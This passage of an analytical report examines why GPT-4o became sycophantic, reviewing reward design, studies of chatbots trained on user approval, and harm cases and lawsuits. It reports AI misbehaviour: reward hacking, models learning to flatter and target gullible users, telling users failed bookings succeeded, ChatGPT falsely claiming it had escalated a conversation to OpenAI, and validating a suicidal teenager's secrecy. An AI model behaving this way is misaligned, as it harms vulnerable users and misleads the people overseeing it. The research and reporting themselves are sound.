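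Restoring weights of 0.8 and 0.2 brings this model back to agreeing 11% of the time. A rollback does the same here, because it brings back a model the developer trained with those weights. But if the model had already learned to agree 60% of the time through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the same weights would leave it agreeing 31% of the time. Users would see agreement drop from 69% to 31% and might reasonably think the problem was solved. Even removing the clicks and giving the primary reward a weight of 1 would leave the model agreeing 17% of the time.

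Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real weights, β, or how often GPT-4o agreed with false beliefs before reinforcement learning. Real answers can also partly agree with a false belief, and a thumbs-up reward will sometimes favour a correction. The example only shows that improving the reward is separate from improving the starting model, and that improving the reward alone can produce a large visible recovery.

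### Do people prefer agreement?

The example assumes that approval favours agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested a closely related assumption by examining which answers people chose in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes from real users of an open website that compares models. For Community Alignment, a project designed to study differences in values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

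The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether any agreement was inappropriate given the claim. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

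| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

People had a modest preference for agreement, though ties were the most common result in every dataset. Much of this preference was reasonable, since a person who is right has good reason to prefer an answer that recognises it. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap in favour of agreement was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers were also less likely to push back inappropriately, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena. The gaps for inappropriate agreement, the behaviour closest to sycophancy, were much smaller.

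There were exceptions. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships with other people, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Such claims arise when someone who is in the wrong in a quarrel wants a chatbot to take their side, and in some of the conversations where ChatGPT's validation caused concern. The user's attitude also mattered. When people who were open to criticism made invalid claims, Chatbot Arena voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

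These results weaken the claim that human feedback broadly rewards flattery, but they don't rule out that a model learns to flatter from it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model a general link between agreement and reward. A small preference can also have a noticeable effect after optimisation. In the worked example, the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gave agreement an advantage of 0.2 in the combined reward, which raised the rate of agreement from 30% to 39%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters who chose agreement 55% of the time would produce the same advantage.

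Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined existing choices but trained no model on them, so they did not observe the amplification in this part of their work. Their grader agreed with a majority of human labellers on 92% of a validation set. Different language models often disagreed about which of two answers was more validating, but all three graders the team tried found a positive gap in every dataset.

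### Why clicks may be worse than comparisons

None of the three datasets contains thumbs-up clicks, and there are reasons to expect clicks to favour agreement more strongly than those datasets do. A rater comparing a flattering reply with a correction may notice what the flattering one left out, but a ChatGPT user usually sees only one answer. Users also click only when they feel like it, whereas raters have to choose every time.

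HH-RLHF crowdworkers who played the part of users also had less at stake than real users, who might have a business plan to defend or a diagnosis to fear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that preferences depend partly on whom a developer asks and what judgement they request. Their comparison supports this, although the datasets also contain different kinds of claims. Arena users, who voted for the answer they liked, strongly preferred responses that validated invalid moral claims, while annotators in a study about values did not. ChatGPT's users are more like the Arena voters, and many have a more personal interest in the answer.

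Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could also discourage sycophancy. Some people find flattery irritating and may give it a thumbs-down, which OpenAI has found usually means something went wrong. The balance between irritated and delighted users probably varies with the topic and how obvious the flattery is, so a reward based on these ratings might discourage crude praise but encourage subtler flattery.

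OpenAI could check much of this without retraining anything. It could take prompts that contain a false belief, write agreeing and correcting answers to each, and score them with the click reward and the primary reward separately, much as Shapira and colleagues did with public reward models. OpenAI could then see from the scores whether the click reward favoured agreement, on which topics, and how strongly the primary reward counteracted it. It would still have to test the earlier model to measure how often the model agreed before reinforcement learning began.

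## Other systems trained on user approval

Other developers have trained chatbots on approval from real or simulated users and published measurements that offer a partial test of OpenAI's diagnosis.

### Meta's heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart emoji to a reply, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned these hearts into a reward signal. The team also considered thumbs-up clicks, but hearts were more closely linked to whether a new user was still active in the second week.

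Only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. The team built a training set of a million replies, 10% of which had one, and trained a reward model to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people rarely react warmly to a refusal. *WildReward* (2026), which looks for feedback in users' follow-up messages, similarly reports that some users complain when a model rightly refuses a sensitive request.

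Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
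| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, and it came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. Han and colleagues explain that effort spent on raising one reward leaves less for the others. Their explanation resembles OpenAI's account of a new signal weakening an older one.

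The "bye" column shows reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the developer didn't intend. People often add a heart as they leave a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight started saying goodbye for no reason, in one case repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

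Otherwise, the most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people are likely to bring up personal beliefs and feelings. But Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed with false claims or endorsed bad plans. Their experiment shows that training on real users' approval can make a chatbot gushing and less helpful, though these were only the milder complaints about GPT-4o.

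### Why Meta stopped short of rewarding clicks directly

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from a different Meta project, reaches a more cautious conclusion about clicks. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted people to use the characters more, and measured both how regularly people used them (breadth) and how much they used them when they did (depth).

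The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies. The team also trained models on real users' behaviour to predict, for example, whether someone would click thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions largely agreed with the annotators' preferences and rose from one version to the next.

Then V12, the twelfth version, failed. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for typical successful versions. On internal conversations, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. V12 also used far more emojis. When Meta tested V12 on the public, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 had overfitted, meaning that training had pushed it towards replies the reward model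 scored highly but unreliably.

V12 is evidence that a chatbot can score very well on a learned reward while real users like it no more than before. It is weaker evidence about training on clicks, because Nie and colleagues never say that click predictions were part of its reward. They do cite V12's failure as one reason to keep click predictions out of reinforcement learning.

The other reason was a set of four biases in the predictions:

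- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a helpful clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the final answer. The thumbs-up predictor therefore favoured wordy answers over questions.
- **Flattering endings.** Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues describe this as the sycophancy problem OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
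- **Uneven label ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can do well by recognising the activity instead of judging the reply.
- **Confounding by earlier turns.** The predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed and too little on the latest reply.

The link to ChatGPT is looser than Nie and colleagues suggest, because a polite goodbye is not sycophantic in itself. But their finding matches the "bye" problem in the heart experiment, and in both cases a model was rewarded for the moment at which people click. The bias against clarifying questions may be more serious, because a good reply to someone with an alarming belief often starts with a question, and a reward that favours confident answers would discourage that.

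The last two biases probably do less direct harm, because a bonus for romantic role-play or an already happy user raises the scores of all replies to a prompt about equally. The bonus matters if a reply can raise its score by steering the conversation, for example towards romance.

Meta reserved its predictions of whether users would click thumbs-up or keep chatting for a smaller role in rejection sampling. In this method, existing models write several replies to a prompt, the system ranks them, and the best one becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning if it scores highly enough. The predictions only added scores to the ranking.

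This limits the damage because a predictor can only choose from replies a model has already written. If a model gives a flattering reply once in 1,000 attempts and the system draws ten replies for each prompt, that reply will appear for at most 1% of prompts, and even a badly biased predictor can't select it more often than that. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update makes the reply more common, so there are more chances to reward it in the next update.

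The protection weakens if a developer repeats the process many times. The heart experiment also used the best of a few replies (four), but it repeated this over roughly 10,000 training steps and still produced the goodbyes.

### Rewarding agreement in a mental-health chatbot

Both Meta projects dealt mainly with casual chat. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, tested the effect of rewarding agreement itself. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict how users would behave after each reply, including whether they would agree with the chatbot, gain an insight, complain or come back another day. The researchers then tried ten ways of weighting these predictions in simulated conversations, with the system picking the best of four candidate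 replies at each turn.

Rewarding a balanced mix of 26 signals raised the predicted chance that a user would return by 1.54 percentage points. Rewarding only users' agreement raised it by 1.47 points, but the simulated users also wrote 2.4 fewer words per message and showed fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues think the users were confiding less, not feeling better. A developer who tracked only return visits and distress would have seen both appear to improve.

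Zhu and colleagues call this sycophancy, although they measured how often users agreed with the chatbot, not how often it agreed with them. The easiest way to get people to agree is to tell them what they already think, but sound advice can also win their agreement.

The researchers did not test the agreement-only version on the public, because the simulations suggested that rewards like it could harm vulnerable people. They tested the balanced mix on about 6,700 real users for three weeks. The share who came back after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the existing chatbot, and users also reported more insights. A reward built from users' reactions can therefore work if it includes signals that limit each other. The agreement-only result is still a warning about how OpenAI chose HH, because a chatbot that is easy to agree with can do well on return visits.

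### Which users receive the flattery

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), published five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues warned about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. They had language models play the users and rate a chatbot's replies. They then trained the chatbot on its best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

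The chatbots started out mostly harmless and learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. One that had given sensible advice about personal problems began to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted support for them. Another told users that failed ticket bookings had succeeded. A chatbot that discussed politics already tended to agree with users, and it came to endorse even their most extreme views.

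In these tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the advice setting so that only 2% of users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful plans, while treating everyone else appropriately. The descriptions it received hinted at who was gullible, but the result held without an explicit hint. This model scored the same on standard sycophancy tests as it had before training.

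As a safeguard, adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

Later work suggests that such targeting is less inevitable than it looked. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their method mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say, whereas Williams and colleagues had picked out rare extremes. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited these users less. Two models that had never had safety training exploited users about as much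 as the smallest chatbots did, so the protection seems to come from safety training rather than size.

In the general advice and political settings, larger models exploited users more. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference to cues in the conversation. Larger models responded more cautiously when told they were acting as a therapist, but they were also better at noticing that a user wanted validation. ChatGPT is normally a general assistant, so the finding that larger models exploited users more is the more relevant one. It is unknown whether that finding holds for a model as large as GPT-4o.

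Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when a model can't identify which users to target. They trained a chatbot on the reactions of simulated users and varied, from 0% to 50%, the share who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

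Before this training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised that figure by another three to four points. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong barely helped at-fault posters. Endorsement rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who didn't.

The model had become more likely to side with posters in general, but it could still tell the two groups apart, since it also endorsed more of the people who had done nothing wrong. When the researchers instead told the model during training what each user wanted, it endorsed users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else.

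HH flattered people widely, so it looks more like the version trained without that information. But ChatGPT gets some clues from a user's wording and stored memories, so it may have learned a mixture of general flattery and targeting.

### How much the cases explain

These cases make OpenAI's diagnosis much more believable. Zhang and colleagues provide the best causal evidence, because endorsement rose when they changed only the mix of users. However, their users were simulated, and most of their results come from one small model. Han and colleagues tested a real product on real people but did not measure sycophancy, and no published study has done both.

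The cases also suggest that instructions do little to counter a bad reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and such effects appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. This fits Parakhin's doubts about correcting HH through its system prompt.

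User feedback still has value. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that models fixed specific problems in their answers more often when they could see the user's feedback. Automated judges often missed the improvement and preferred a worse answer. A developer who replaced all user feedback with an automated judge could therefore lose useful corrections.

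An automated judge can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a grader whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions de-emphasised those values. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more sycophantic without a reward based on user approval.

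A model can develop a habit during training even when that habit isn't rewarded. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so using emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations. It might pick up a flattering tone in the same way, though nobody tested this.

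For these reasons, the cases can't show how much of GPT-4o's sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's model and feedback signal also differed from those in the cases.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the model without any validation-seeking users, it endorsed 34–36% of posters who were at fault, about the same as before training. Removing the incentive to validate users prevented this rate from rising but did not lower it, so better feedback may leave a model's existing tendency to agree in place.

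## How ChatGPT behaved after the rollback

From the end of April 2025 until August, when GPT-5 became the default model, most ChatGPT users used GG, the March version. OpenAI had trained GG before it began using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a separate reward signal. If that signal was the only cause of the worst behaviour, the behaviour should have stopped in May.

The rollback makes the summer of 2025 a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody designed, but other things changed too. OpenAI changed the system prompt in the same few days and wrote on 29 April that it was "actively testing new fixes", so ChatGPT may have been different in July than in early May. Weekly users also grew from about 500 million in April to 800 million by the autumn. Even if the risk to each user had stayed the same, that growth would have produced about 60% more bad cases.

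### Evidence that GG was sycophantic

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered both HH, the update OpenAI withdrew, and GG, the version it restored. OpenAI went back to GG anyway to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Altman's remark is only one line on social media, and he may have been thinking mainly of HH. Two days later, OpenAI said the restored version, GG, had "more balanced behavior". Both statements can be true, since GG only had to be less sycophantic than HH to count as more balanced.

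There were also warning signs before HH existed. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hadn't seen this behaviour before. GG came out on 27 March, so many of the emails were probably about versions of GPT-4o older than GG. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the April update.

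Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who once led the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, tested ChatGPT soon after the rollback. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025), he argued that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy and asked what they would have shown. In the subtitle, as listed in Gwern's *‘GPT-4 nonfiction’ directory*, he calls his results "extremely weird" and concludes that "We're a long way from making AI behave." This is evidence against a complete fix, but "weird" could describe leftover flattery, needless contradiction or both.

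OpenAI later compared GPT-4o's sycophancy with GPT-5's. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores (lower is better) of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for GPT-5's main model on its page *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% less common among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. If the tests compared the new model with the GPT-4o that people had been using until then, GPT-4o was sycophantic three to four times as often.

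These figures are the best sign that the rollback left a good deal of sycophancy in place. They show that OpenAI could still remove a lot more, but not how much the rollback removed, because the label "GPT-4o (baseline)" doesn't identify a version and there is no score for HH.

### What the click reward can't explain

If OpenAI first introduced the click reward in April, it can't have made ChatGPT sycophantic in March, so something else made GG agreeable and prompted the strange emails.

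OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal before the April update, which surprised Willison because the company had been collecting the data for a couple of years. Earlier versions may still have learned from this feedback indirectly, so users' approval may have contributed to the sycophancy that remained after the rollback.

User approval can also shape a model without being used in training. If OpenAI used A/B tests to choose GG and earlier versions, as it did with HH, it may have picked a slightly more flattering candidate each time. Like Meta's rejection sampling, this kind of selection has a weaker effect than reinforcement learning, but the effect could have added up over GPT-4o's several rounds if each winner became the starting point for the next.

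The click reward could still explain why HH was so much worse than GG. OpenAI's diagnosis would then correctly explain the sudden jump in sycophancy in April, but not the sycophancy that was already there.

### Cases before and after the April update

Some reports of people who came to harm while using ChatGPT include dates, so they provide another check. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a 2025 article from DeepLearning.AI, includes a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission in March and a delusion about living in a simulation in May. The table lists these and other events with the version that was the default at the time.

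| Date in 2025 | Event | Default version |
|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI's leaders receive strange emails; a complaint about ChatGPT reaches the Federal Trade Commission | Mostly the version before GG |
| 11 April | Adam Raine dies | GG |
| 25 April | Alex Taylor dies | HH, or GG if the update had not reached him |
| May | Allan Brooks's delusional episode begins; another user comes to believe in a simulation | GG |

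The date of a case identifies only the default version at the time, and paying users could choose other models. Still, some cases happened before the April update and others after it. A single serious failure under GG would show that ChatGPT could fail this way without HH or the click reward.

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old in California who signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and in its final messages it gave him practical instructions. He died on 11 April, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. That was two weeks after OpenAI released GG and two weeks before it released HH. If he was using the default model, he was talking to GG in the last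 days of his life, and GG is the version that OpenAI restored at the end of April.

Sycophancy may be only part of what went wrong. Giving a suicidal teenager instructions for harming himself is a failure of ordinary safety training, whether or not the reply flatters him. Agreeing that he shouldn't confide in his parents is more plausibly sycophantic, because the chatbot supports his wish for secrecy when he badly needs someone to resist it.

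*An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. Taylor came to believe in April that he had contacted a conscious being inside ChatGPT, and later that OpenAI had murdered it. On 25 April he told ChatGPT that he planned to shed blood and to make the police shoot him. Its first replies appeared to encourage his anger, but then its safety filters took effect and it urged him to get help. Police shot him dead that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

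OpenAI finished releasing HH on the same day, so Taylor may have been talking to HH at the end. But the release had begun only the day before, and his belief had already gone through two stages, so it probably formed while he was talking to GG.

### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter in Toronto with no history of mental illness, began a delusional episode in May, after the rollback. Over about three weeks, he spent 300 hours in a conversation with ChatGPT that ran to more than a million words. ChatGPT convinced him that he had invented a mathematical formula that could break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

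Brooks had doubts, and at one point he asked ChatGPT whether it was just hyping him up. It could have corrected him each time he asked such a question, but it kept agreeing with him. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who reviewed several such cases, count more than fifty times that ChatGPT reassured him that his discovery was real.

With Brooks's permission, Adler tried to measure how much ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in the transcript. He used public classifiers, programs that label each message according to whether it shows a particular behaviour. OpenAI had developed them with MIT for a study of how people use ChatGPT emotionally, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025).

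Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks were labelled as "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. ChatGPT was mostly agreeing with false claims in this conversation. Frequent agreement isn't always sycophantic, and a person who asks for help with a cover letter may also get a lot of it.

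The percentages describe one conversation, which Adler picked because it had gone badly wrong, so they can't show how often GG behaved like this or whether HH or a later model would have scored lower on the same messages. They are better evidence that OpenAI could have noticed the behavior. Adler told Nolan that the company had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system.

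Brooks broke free of the delusion with the help of Google's chatbot, Gemini, and then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. Adler (2025) quotes its replies in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation "internally right now", and hours later it claimed that several critical flags had been submitted and that a human would review them. It had no way to do any of this. The claims were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

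This could be an ordinary hallucination, in which a model makes up something plausible. But it also fits the pattern of the previous three weeks. ChatGPT had been telling Brooks what he wanted to hear, first that he was a genius and now that someone would deal with the problem.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, describing severe psychological harm. In its first personal reply, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. When he objected, the team warned him about hallucinations and encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any incorrect or otherwise problematic response. But Brooks had little reason to do that while he believed in his discovery, and he had already been harmed by the time he stopped believing in it.

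OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had been talking to an "earlier version of ChatGPT". It said it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks during long sessions. OpenAI made this statement in October 2025, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, so the earlier version was most likely GG, the model it had brought back to fix the problem.

### The lawsuits

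Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco court on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the plaintiffs' side. Fortune (2025) reported that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but let them continue because the company put engagement ahead of safety. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, states in its *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Raine did.

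In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT had not caused it and that Raine had misused the product. It said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

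The two sides' accounts of the messages don't necessarily conflict. Over months of conversation, ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still undermined that advice in other messages. The harder question for the court is what difference those other messages made to someone already at risk. The case was still ongoing in March 2026, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Raine v. OpenAI*.

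In December 2025, the estate of a woman killed in a murder-suicide in Connecticut filed another lawsuit, with the same lead lawyer as the Raines. According to Fortune, the estate alleges that Altman overrode safety objections, and that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o that year, so the estate is probably blaming the original model, not a later update. If the estate is right, replacing the April 2025 version with the March 2025 one could not have fixed the fault.

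Courts have mostly dealt with procedure so far. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He found that parallel proceedings in state court would not settle all the claims. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

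In another lawsuit, in July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking, leading him to attempt suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, with complaints that shared long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations echo earlier ones against Meta. The state suits cover much more than one model's sycophancy, so the growing number of cases is a poor measure of it.

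### What the dates leave open

The cases can't measure how common such episodes were. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Researchers cited by Nolan counted at least 17 people who had fallen into delusional spirals with chatbots, and linked at least three of them to ChatGPT. Both totals depend on who came forward and who was looking for cases. After the first stories appeared, more people probably recognised their own experience and contacted a journalist or a lawyer, so a rise in reports over the summer would not prove that ChatGPT had become more dangerous.

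OpenAI, which has much better data, estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is more than 10,000 times the number of cases the *Times* found. But OpenAI took its sample after releasing GPT-5, so the estimate doesn't describe GG, and many of those people would have had symptoms without a chatbot. According to an article from Santa Clara University, Adler has also warned that AI companies tend to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

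Cause is just as hard to establish. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* asks whether chatbots drive people into psychosis or mostly attract people who were already ill. Taylor had serious diagnoses before his crisis, while Brooks had none. Pierre, an expert quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, says that people without earlier problems typically get into trouble after using chatbots for hours on end, often without sleeping or eating. These sessions could be a cause, since sleep loss can bring on mania, or a symptom, since a person who is becoming manic may stop sleeping and talk all night. In OpenAI's study with MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more.

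The cases also don't show what another model would have done. Gemini recognised Brooks's delusion when ChatGPT hadn't, but this doesn't show that Gemini is safer. According to a *New York Times* extract on Longreads, Gemini saw the whole fantastical scenario in his first message, while ChatGPT had helped to build it piece by piece. GG might also have recognised the delusion in a fresh conversation. A fair test would have to give each model the same long history and compare their replies to Brooks's next message.

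## Agreement learned before preference training: studies of open models

Researchers disagreed about where sycophancy comes from before GPT-4o existed. In 2022 Perez and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that large base models tended to side with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback had little effect on this tendency. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found the same tendency in the base versions of Google's PaLM models. It increased with model size and again after instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example tasks. But Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, recount that the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.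 Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, pointed to human preferences instead. All five chatbots they tested were sycophantic, and in a set of human ratings, whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it.

Sharma and colleagues tested finished chatbots, which have usually been through both SFT and preference training, so the tests couldn't separate the effects of the two stages. The preferences they measured were also modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning a comparison by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were more likely to win too. When they optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later examined the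 same collection of ratings, HH-RLHF. The preference for agreeable answers shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points as the stakes of the user's claim rose, but in ratings from Chatbot Arena it doubled.

Unlike OpenAI with GPT-4o, some developers of open models publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Several studies from 2026 compare these checkpoints.

### Scores after each stage

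For *Don't Blame The Preferences*, researchers at Yale and Duke ran three sets of tests on three small models: SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. In SycEval, a user pushes a wrong answer to a maths or medical question, sometimes with an invented citation, and the score is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones. In the opinion test, from Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their views before asking a question, and the score is how often the model sides with them. A model with no bias would score 50%. ELEPHANT mostly covers personal advice, and its score averages how often replies validate the user's feelings, how often they avoid direct guidance and how often they accept the user's premise.

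| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
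| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine rows, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by 4.2 points on average.

The 92% figure slightly understates the effect of preference training. On the opinion test, where 50% is neutral, Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42 points above after preference training, so 83% of the final bias was in place after SFT. OLMo 3 also became more sycophantic on all three tests during preference training, so preference training mattered more in some recipes than in others.

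The largest increase after SFT came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, and is meant to reward correctness rather than approval. OLMo 3 sided with users 81.8% of the time before this stage and 93.5% after it.

### Sympathy and acceptance in personal advice
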